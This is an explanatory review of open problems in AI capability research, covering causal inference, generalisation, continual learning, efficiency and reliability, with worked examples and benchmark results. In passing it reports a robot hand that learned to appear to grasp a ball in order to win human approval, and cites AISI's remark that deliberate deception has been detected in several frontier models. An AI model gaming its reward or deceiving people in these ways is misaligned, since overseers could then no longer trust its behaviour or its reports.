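# Unsolved problems in AI capability research: causal models, generalisation, continual learning, efficiency and reliability

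## How current AI systems learn, and what researchers say they lack

A capability gap is something people do markedly better than AI systems, even when the test is fair and the system is well configured. Researchers keep returning to five of these gaps. AI systems have weak causal models, meaning they poorly represent what would change if someone altered one part of a system from outside. They generalise poorly to tasks unlike those in their training. They stop learning when training stops. They use enormous amounts of data and computation. They are also unreliable, and a system that solves a hard problem can fail an easy one, or fail the same hard problem on the next try.

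All five claims describe systems that keep changing, and some limits that experts named only a few years ago no longer apply. The claims also matter beyond engineering, because a system that learned on the job or coped better with unfamiliar situations might become easier or harder for people to predict and direct. Most of the five gaps result at least partly from how developers build these systems.

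### From raw text to a trained model

The most capable general-purpose systems, which the industry calls frontier models, are neural networks. These are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to January 2023, describes the 2010s as a search for a network design that could learn from very large amounts of data and a way to learn from unlabelled data, which is most of the data there is. The design was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and the way to learn from unlabelled data was pretraining.

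Pretraining starts with a program that cuts text into tokens, short chunks such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss. Over a text of T tokens the loss is

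L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the network gave the true next token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability of one. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little in that direction. The program repeats this with each new batch of text, through trillions of tokens.

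The network picks up grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help with the prediction, without anyone teaching it either subject. This procedure already suggests some of the gaps. The network learns from text people wrote, without acting and observing the results, and it learns in a very large number of small steps.

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so training a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leech and colleagues reproduce a chart of 121 leading systems since 1950, which shows training computation growing exponentially, with faster growth from about 2010. Developers kept paying for that growth because the loss falls along smooth curves, known as scaling laws,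 as computation and data increase. Leech and colleagues report that these laws had held over eight orders of magnitude.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on the judgements of human raters, often using another model in place of the raters. The stage that has most improved mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on tasks whose outcome a program can check. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three pass the check. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. One common version subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so each successful attempt scores +0.625 and each failed one −0.375. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more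 probable and those in failed attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Models trained this way write out long stretches of working before they answer.

The method requires a way to check answers, which many tasks lack. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for studying advanced models, says that developers get a robust reward signal where right answers are easy to confirm, and that AI systems already match human experts in parts of mathematics and coding. The results of a strategic decision may take years to appear, and it is then hard to tell which action caused them. Judgements of taste cannot be scored at all. AI systems are therefore uneven partly because a program can mark only some tasks.

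### After release

Once training ends, the developer normally fixes the weights and releases the model. Every user gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. Developers later update the weights in batches, by training and releasing new versions.

In the meantime the model can adapt in two ways. One is in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input. A model shown three examples of an invented notation will often continue in that notation, but it doesn't retain the notation after the input ends. The other is outside memory, where ordinary software stores notes, documents or past conversations, searches them when a new request arrives, and copies the relevant pieces into the input, leaving the network unchanged.

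Leech and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most systems entirely lacked three abilities: persistence, or carrying information over from one session to the next; range, or planning far ahead and breaking a large plan into smaller ones; and continual learning, or taking in new information while keeping what was useful from before. External memory now provides much of the persistence, but it does not provide continual learning in the full sense, because the network itself does not improve from experience.

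Kriuk (2026) proposes, in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, that a system is "narrow" if a human has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances call for new behaviour. By that standard most large models are narrow, however many subjects they cover, because people write the prompts, build the document search and run the retraining. The definition gives too little credit to in-context learning. A model that picks up a user's notation from three examples has done some of the adapting, and so has a software agent that keeps its own notes. The definition is still useful because it focuses on who does the adapting rather than on how many things the system can do.

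### Forty limitations and five questions

Researchers were listing the limitations of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, before today's models existed. The blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018) reviews two such lists. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, named ten limitations and argued that progress in the field might be about to stall. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of cause and effect, argued that the methods of the day could not deal with counterfactuals or with confounding, where a hidden third factor makes two things look causally linked.

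*Deep Limitations?* (Cremer, 2021) collects the views of both critics and supporters of deep learning. In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 people: eight machine-learning researchers, seven researchers from other parts of computer science, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked them what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as algorithms that together perform like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Together they named 40 limitations. Cremer did not rank or check them, and she warned that several overlap.

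The more durable result came from the disagreements. Cremer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both brought up, but as support for opposite conclusions, and found five:

- Abstraction. Do artificial neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Generalisation. Does the way they generalise give grounds for optimism?
- Explanatory causal models. Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compressed causal models of the environment with deep learning?
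- Emergence of planning. Will sufficiently complex training environments be enough for long-term, hierarchical planning to develop?
- Intervention. Will deep learning support, and will it need, learning by intervening in a complex, real environment?

The five questions reflected a more general split between optimists and pessimists. The optimists noted how much progress had come from more data and computation, and thought it plausible that the field already had all the basic ideas it needed. One of them told Cremer that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that more scale could not replace them, because deep learning needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. They often argued from animal intelligence, and one compared the optimists' confidence to religion.

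The interviews predate every model in use today, and the list of 40 limitations is dated. It includes an insufficient ability to construct and take apart sentences by the rules of grammar, which nobody would list now. Cremer chose her interviewees for variety of argument, so the study cannot show how common any view was. The five questions remain more relevant than the 40 limitations, probably because they concern how the networks work, which a higher score on some task does not settle. Cremer proposed settling them by having pessimists set the tasks that would change their minds and optimists try to solve them.

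Leech and colleagues adopted her five questions and added a sixth about sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. They had already found continual learning missing, and they also observed that the best systems lacked reliability, so their work covers all five of the familiar gaps.

### Later lists

In its October 2025 account, AISI considered a different target, AI able to automate most cognitive labour. It drew on a literature review, a workshop and interviews with experts inside and outside the institute. The report identifies eight limitations, six of which are described in the published summary. AI systems were weaker on tasks whose results are hard to verify, on tasks that take people a long time, and in messy real environments. They were also not reliable enough, adapted poorly on the job and produced little original insight.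 AISI illustrates the difficulty with real environments by citing a trial in which the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, which did not make a profit.

AISI acknowledges that its evidence is slanted, because it mostly interviewed people who think that further scaling of language models will be enough. Such people are likely to describe shortfalls as levels of performance still to reach, rather than as parts missing from the design. Even so, some of them thought that cognitive labour could not be fully automated without continual learning, and this view carries more weight coming from them than it would from sceptics. The assessment describes systems as of September 2025, and its items can go out of date, as Cremer's grammar item did.

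*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

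Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday, applying a format agreed earlier in the week, or giving the main conflict of a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of long-term memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They regard the usual remedies as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. For example, developers put a whole codebase into the input to make up for missing memory, or attach a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. They argue that very long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the network's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

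Critics have mostly objected to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory still gets nine points for speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the scores with geometric means, which multiply the parts instead of adding them, so one near-zero part greatly lowers the result. GPT-5's working-memory score falls from 43.8 out of 100, the plain average of its four parts, to 1.9. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this and advise reporting the whole profile along with the total. Neither objection changes the zero for memory, and if anything, both critics think it should count for more.

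The most recent list, by Kriuk, names seven problems that would have to be solved to achieve any general intelligence: learning from limited data, generalisation outside the training distribution, compositional reasoning (combining known concepts in new ways), continual learning, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, inferring what a vague instruction is meant to achieve, and adapting without human help. He argues that most of them are one problem, the inability to adapt without human help. This is the thesis of his book, and he reports no experiments, so the grouping is better read as a proposal than as a finding.

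| List | Causal models | Generalisation | Continual learning | Data and compute efficiency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer, the five questions | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Leech and colleagues | yes, from Cremer | yes, from Cremer | yes | data only | yes |
| AISI, the six in its summary | no | partly (messy environments) | yes | no | yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | no | partly (novel problems) | yes (memory storage) | no | partly (hallucination) |
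| Kriuk | no | yes | yes | data only | partly (knowing its limits) |

Continual learning appears on every list except Cremer's five questions. Causal models appeared earlier but are missing from all three lists since 2025. The gaps on a list depend to a fair extent on who was consulted and what theory was used, so this absence doesn't necessarily mean that the problem has been solved. Cremer's interviewees included specialists in causality, AISI sought out people who expect scaling to work, and Hendrycks and colleagues began from a theory of human test scores in which causal reasoning is not one of the broad abilities. None of the lists includes compute efficiency as a separate gap, perhaps because researchers think they can make up for inefficiency by spending more money.

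### When a shortfall is a real gap

The lists depend heavily on who wrote them, so each item needs to be checked against measurements. Most of this checking uses three tests.

If a weakness is a real gap, it should persist in newer and larger models. In the Hendrycks scores, mathematics rose from 4 points for GPT-4 to the full 10 for GPT-5, and reasoning about novel problems rose from 0 to 7, so those weaknesses were temporary, or at least shrinking. Memory storage stayed at zero, as did the credit for avoiding hallucination (the confident statement of false information), which is worth 4 points. However, the project's page gives scores for only these two models, so the scores show at most that the memory gap persisted from 2023 to 2025.

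A real gap in capability also persists with better prompts and tools. Leech and colleagues point out that demonstrations of language models tend to set a lower bound on what the models can do, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Some errors may be unrelated to ability. AISI notes that hallucinations could come from training that rewards confident claims, or from deliberate deception, which researchers have detected in several frontier models.

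This test casts doubt on the zero score for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues discount workarounds on principle, which suits a study of the mind's components but is too strict for judging what AI systems cannot do. An assistant that saves notes to a file can retrieve yesterday's grocery list, and the user has no reason to care where it was stored. If there is a real gap in memory, it is in skills that improve with practice and in the feel for a job that a new employee has after two months, because notes are much less obviously a substitute for these.

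Finally, people must do clearly better than the AI system when both have the same information, time and tools. This is the comparison that researchers most often skip. A score of 100 on the Hendrycks scale represents a person who has mastered all ten abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is a higher bar than a college degree, so a score of 57 does not measure the distance to an ordinary adult. Unequal conditions can also make a system look better than it is. GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, which does not lower its score on an untimed test. A model's training data may also have included the test questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording them and checking whether the score drops.

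### Foreseeing and controlling AI systems

Two more terms describe what progress on a gap would mean for safety. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will be able to do and how it will behave. Controllability is how well people can direct, limit, correct or stop it.

The definition of predictability covers both what a system can do and what it will do in a particular case. Knowing the first is not enough to predict the second, and both are hard to forecast for AI systems. Scaling laws let developers estimate a future model's loss, but not which skills it will have. Step-by-step reasoning, summarisation and the use of analogies all emerged with scale, and users often discover what a model can do only after its release.

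An AI system's behaviour can surprise people even when its abilities are modest and well understood. Leech and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball, with human approval as the reward. It learned to look as though it were grasping the ball. The developers had failed to foresee which of the hand's possible movements the training would favour, though nobody had underestimated its dexterity.

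Predictability and controllability are separate properties. An operator can shut down a program whose behaviour they cannot predict, and can also foresee a failure they cannot prevent. Fixed weights help with both properties, because people use the same network that the developer tested. Kriuk, who wants systems that reconfigure themselves, grants that this is a strength of the present design, because regulators in medicine, finance and transport rely on bounds on a system's error rate. Those bounds hold only while the system stays unchanged and its inputs resemble those in the test.

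## Cause and effect: what observation alone cannot settle

Judea Pearl objected that deep learning methods could not deal with confounding or counterfactuals. His objection comes from a mathematical argument about data, which shows that any learner, whether a statistician, a child or a neural network, is limited in what it can find out about causes by observing without intervening. Whether this limit applies to today's AI systems depends on how much of their training consists only of observation.

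### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as how often patients who took a drug recovered. Intervention concerns the results of acting, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations.

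*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels with one mathematical object, the structural causal model. It has four parts: background variables, whose values are set outside the model; the variables under study; an equation for each of these, giving its value from other variables and the background; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each equation represents a mechanism that works in only one direction. For example, a barometer's reading depends on air pressure, but moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

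In one of their examples, someone rolls two dice and records only the sum, X, and the difference, Y. The difference is zero in 6 of the 36 possible rolls, a probability of 1/6. An observer who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show one, so the probability of a zero difference, given that sum, is 1. The record-keeper could instead write down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, which Pearl writes as do(X = 2). The do-operator replaces the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Writing down 2 doesn't affect the dice, so the probability of a zero difference is 1/6 again.

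Counterfactuals need one more step, which Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have. To work out what would have happened to the patients who died untreated, one keeps the background conditions that fit those facts, changes the treatment equation and recalculates. About 2% of them would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of those who survived untreated would have died with it. No experiment can check either figure directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

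### The kidney-stone example

The same reversal occurs in real medical records. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones, and counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) used the comparison to show how a total can mislead.

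| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the patients who had A had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had B. The overall results therefore compare mostly hard cases with mostly easy ones.

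To estimate what would happen if everyone had the same treatment, one has to apply each treatment's success rates to the same mix of stones. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. This gives

- for A: 0.51 × 81/87 + 0.49 × 192/263 = 0.833
- for B: 0.51 × 234/270 + 0.49 × 55/80 = 0.779

so A is better, by about 83% to 78%. The calculation is an instance of the adjustment formula. With x for the treatment, y for success and z for stone size, the formula is

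P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

The plain success rate among patients who had treatment x is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights the results by the stone sizes of the patients who got that treatment, whereas the adjusted rate weights them by the stone sizes of all patients. The adjustment formula follows from the do-operator. The probability of any combination of size, treatment and success is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z), and the middle factor describes how doctors choose a treatment. An intervention replaces that choice, so the do-operator removes that factor.

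The formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. Stone size must account for every common cause of treatment and success. If surgeons also preferred B for frail patients, 83% and 78% would be wrong, and the table would not show the error. Both treatments must occur for both sizes of stone, because otherwise the sum is missing a success rate. The treatment must also not affect z.

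The last assumption can change which treatment is better. Suppose the same counts came from a study of two heart drugs in which doctors assigned the drugs by tossing a coin, and the rows separated patients with low and high blood pressure a month later. Drug B would then have brought far more patients into the low-pressure group, where patients do better. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove this part of the drug's benefit, so the unadjusted totals would be correct and B would be the better treatment. Because the two tables would contain the same numbers, a learner given only those numbers could not know which treatment to recommend, however many patients they covered.

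### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that knowing every answer at one level almost never determines the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, as Ibeling and Icard also show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). The step from intervention to counterfactuals has a few exceptions, such as fully deterministic systems.

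Observations alone don't settle the effect of an intervention, because two mechanisms can produce the same observations but respond differently when someone intervenes. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two coin flips. In the first mechanism, one coin decides whether a patient is treated and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, the patient is treated if the coins match. The patient recovers if the first coin is heads, or if the first is tails, the second is heads and the patient is treated. Without intervention, this last case never arises, because patients whose coins don't match aren't treated. Both mechanisms therefore produce the same records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treated or untreated and recovered or not. But if a doctor treats everyone, half recover under the first mechanism and three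 quarters under the second.

Similarly, experiments cannot settle some counterfactual questions. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients given a drug recover and half die, and the same proportions recover and die in the group not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would have died without it and kill every patient who would have recovered. Both possibilities would produce the same results, so we cannot determine from the trial whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

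More data of the same kind, a larger network or more computation cannot overcome the limit in the theorem, because the data lack the necessary information. Learning about causes from observation is still possible, because assumptions can supply that information, as the assumption about stone size did. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) treat the need for such assumptions as part of what defines the field.

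### Why training on text is more than watching

Much of what people write records interventions and their results, so pretraining on text is a less clear case of learning by association than it seems. A report of a randomised trial contains the answer to a question at the second level, as does a post by a programmer who changed one line and found that the crashes stopped. A network that learns to predict the results section of a trial report from its methods section is learning to predict the effect of an intervention, even though it doesn't intervene in anything. Text also contains explanations, which are often statements about mechanisms.

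In later training, models also take actions. A model that edits a program and reruns the tests sets a variable and observes the result, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the second level. The theorem therefore doesn't show that current AI systems lack causal knowledge. However, models in this training mostly act on things like code, where a program can check the outcome, and they don't run experiments on economies or patients.

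Sceptics answer that a model trained on such text may only repeat the causal facts in it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a learner can pick up a more general skill, how to experiment and use the results. They reasoned that a learner could learn by imitation to first change each variable to see what it affects, and then use what it has found to reach a goal. Experimenting this way in a new situation would supply the causal information that the training data lacked.

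The simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed with every episode. The agent had five steps in which to intervene and observe, and was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by copying the recorded actions of an expert program, and D never affected E in those records, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which the main influence on E ran through D, including some in which changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent scored close to the maximum. Its actions matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, or following correlations.

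In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent also learned to experiment on only those five, in combinations it had not seen in training. An agent that could only observe at test time failed the task. Lampinen and colleagues report that a 70-billion-weight language model could follow such strategies when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Although the agent learned passively, its training records were full of the expert's interventions, so they were not observational data in Pearl's sense. The experiments refute the stronger claim that a system must act during training to learn to discover causes. Their conditions were favourable, with unlimited near-optimal demonstrations, few variables, and the freedom to experiment on all of them. Ordinary text is much messier, and many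 important decisions cannot be tested first.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. A weakness in that model therefore matters, because the agent cannot cope with new conditions by relying instead on some other regularity learned in training.

The agent makes a single decision, and its score depends on that decision and on the state of its environment. The decision does not alter the environment, just as a diagnosis does not alter the disease. No single decision is best in all circumstances. The demanding assumption is that the agent does well under distribution shift, when the situations it meets in use differ from those it was trained on. It must do well after every shift that comes from changing environment variables individually, in combination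 or at random, including variables it cannot see. This means that its regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible one, must stay within a fixed limit. The agent is told what has changed but is not retrained.

Given these assumptions, someone who knows the scoring rule and sees only the agent's decisions under the shifts can work out how the variables that influence the score affect one another, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has small regret, the errors grow in proportion to that regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those whose parameters balance exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after such shifts.

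The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches its decision. For example, an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a pavement is wet, and turning on a sprinkler wets the pavement with probability 0.8, which the observer doesn't know. The observer describes a shift to the agent: with probability q the sprinkler is on and the pavement gets wet with its usual probability, and otherwise the pavement is kept dry. Guessing "wet" is then right with probability 0.8q, and guessing "dry" with probability 1 − 0.8q. A perfect agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.625, where the two probabilities are equal. The observer finds this point by trying different values of q, and calculates the unknown probability as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the sprinkler off shows whether the sprinkler affects the pavement. In larger systems, the procedure works backwards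 from the score, one variable at a time.

The theorem does not show that any present AI system meets its conditions. No system is known to perform well after every possible change to its environment, and one that handles fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. The theorem also does not show that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the direction of cause and effect, a learner without further assumptions cannot find the causal model, and so cannot perform well after every change. The result therefore makes Pearl's objection more precise. A system whose training lacks the necessary causal information will fail after some changes to its environment, however well it scores on familiar cases.

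### Agents that pursue many goals

Many AI agents do alter their environment, and they face new goals more often than redesigned surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for such agents in *General agents contain world models*. Researchers apply the term "world model" to anything from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In the theorem, it means a table of transition probabilities, which gives the likelihood of each next state for every state and action.

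The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them and can get from any one to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

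√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle 51-step goals, and at most about 0.053 if it can handle 201-step goals. Longer goals require more accurate knowledge because small errors accumulate.

The argument again uses the point at which an agent switches goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 pulls: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A competent agent pursues the more likely one. If it switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches about 30, the probability is close to 0.3.

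Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. Other agents need a predictive world model, but it need not cover rare events or be fully causal. If two features always change together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which drives the other, but it needs to know if it must cope with changes to the mechanism. By this measure, adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

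Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Real environments are rarely so small or so fully visible. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the visibility assumption. The 2025 theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but it does not show that the agent uses a world model when it plans, or that any current language model is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

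Richens and colleagues see a benefit for safety, because overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, and the extracted model would improve as the agent did. That would help people predict the consequences of an action, but not which actions the agent will choose when left alone, because the method works by giving the agent its goals. A better causal model also does not make an agent's aims safer. Richens and Everitt show that the same model supports good decisions for any objective that depends on the variables it covers, so an agent that fails less often in unfamiliar conditions would also be more effective at pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

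## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A language model can answer a causal question correctly by remembering the fact from its training text, exploiting a quirk in the question's wording, or working the answer out from the evidence. Early tests did little to distinguish between these. Scores have since risen steeply, and researchers now argue more about why models answer correctly than about how often they do.

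### Three early tests

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which models were given the names of two quantities and asked which was the cause. One pair was altitude and temperature, where altitude is the cause. GPT-4 got about 97% of the pairs right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 was given only the names of the quantities, while the earlier methods used only measurements of them. Anyone who has read that mountaintops are cold can answer the altitude question, so the test mostly measures causal knowledge. Kıcıman and colleagues also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised parts of the data set.

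CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues published in 2023, gives the model the facts it needs, so the model only has to reason from them. A program builds each question from a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) and a set of probabilities. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels, and the answer is always yes or no.

A question of this kind might state that age affects both who takes a vitamin and who recovers from an illness, and that the vitamin also affects recovery. Young people recover 60% of the time with the vitamin and 70% without it. Old people recover 30% of the time with it and 40% without. The model must say whether giving people the vitamin would make recovery more likely. The correct answer is no, because the vitamin lowers the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups. But if nine in ten takers are young and nine in ten non-takers are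 old, takers recover more often overall, the same reversal as for kidney stones, and a model that compares the overall rates will answer yes. GPT-4 scored 71.0% on a new set of CLadder questions that Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. Random guessing would score about 50%.

Corr2Cause, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gives a model only correlations. In a typical item, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the model has to judge whether A directly causes C. The test assumes that there are no hidden variables and that no effects cancel exactly. C therefore cannot be a common cause of A and B, or a link in a chain between them, because A and B would then be correlated. A and B must both cause C, so the claim is valid. If instead all three were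 correlated, and A and B became independent once C was known, three causal arrangements would fit. The claim would then count as invalid, because it has to hold in every arrangement that fits.

Most Corr2Cause claims are invalid, so a model can achieve high accuracy by labelling every claim invalid. Researchers therefore report precision (the share of claims labelled valid that are valid), recall (the share of valid claims labelled valid), and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compared GPT-4's original result with those of two reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering.

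| Corr2Cause result | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.1 | 31.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53.3 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70.2 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, four prompts in sequence | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

GPT-4 did barely better than guessing. The two newer models did better partly because their prompts spelled out a standard statistical procedure for recovering causal graphs. In the four-prompt version, o3-mini worked through this procedure one stage at a time. Still, the instructions help only if the model carries out the procedure correctly.

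Training directly on the test's examples made performance much more fragile. According to Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, a small language model trained this way in the original study reached an F1 of 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions, evidently because it had learned the test's phrasing.

### What a high score on CLadder means

CLadder scores have also risen. Clarke and colleagues measured 94.7% for GPT-5.5 and 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both 2026 models run at medium reasoning effort. They doubt that causal reasoning explains these scores.

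A random forest, a simple predictor that combines many decision trees, scored 86.8% on the causal reasoning benchmark CLadder after training on surface features of its questions. These features included the question's length, certain phrases, and which of two probabilities was larger. In many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer, even when five more follow. In another type, the program that writes the questions sets the answer purely by whether the question contains a "not". CLadder data has been public since 2023, in many copies, so recent models have probably trained on some of it.

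Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal graph, which should be necessary to solve the questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five frontier models. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, changing "hard-working" to "working" made GPT-5.2 go from always right to almost always wrong over 100 runs.

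This shows that a system can score well on CLadder without reasoning about causes, but it is less certain that the newest models do so. GPT-5.5 scores 81.4% when it answers immediately and 94.7% when it first reasons at length. The model presumably had the same exposure to CLadder in both settings, so memorised patterns alone don't explain the 13-point difference, though long reasoning could also help a model apply a shortcut carefully. Some questions can also still be answered after the deletions. For example, if the graph shows that two things don't influence each other, the effect is zero whatever the missing numbers were.

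Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't transfer. But GPT-3.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about chance, and the lack of improvement across three years of models suggests a problem with the set-up. The prompt's demand for a one-word answer may have contributed. The ablations on CLadder are much better evidence than this comparison.

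### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models "cannot be causal" and only recite causal knowledge embedded in their training text. Their explanation is that text itself states causal facts. A writer who knows that altitude affects temperature produces sentences in which "altitude", "causes" and "temperature" appear in that order. A network can learn this pattern by association alone, and then correctly answer a question about an intervention without being able to work out the intervention's effect. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that behind such text is a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables encode facts about other causal models. They also found that the models of 2023 were "weak" parrots even at recitation.

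The conjecture predicts that models will fail when they have no memorised answer to recite. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this. A program invents a system of variables, names them with random strings, and hides the equations that connect them. Within a budget, the model can observe the system or run experiments that set some variables to chosen values. It must then name the direct causes of one outcome and estimate the size of each effect.

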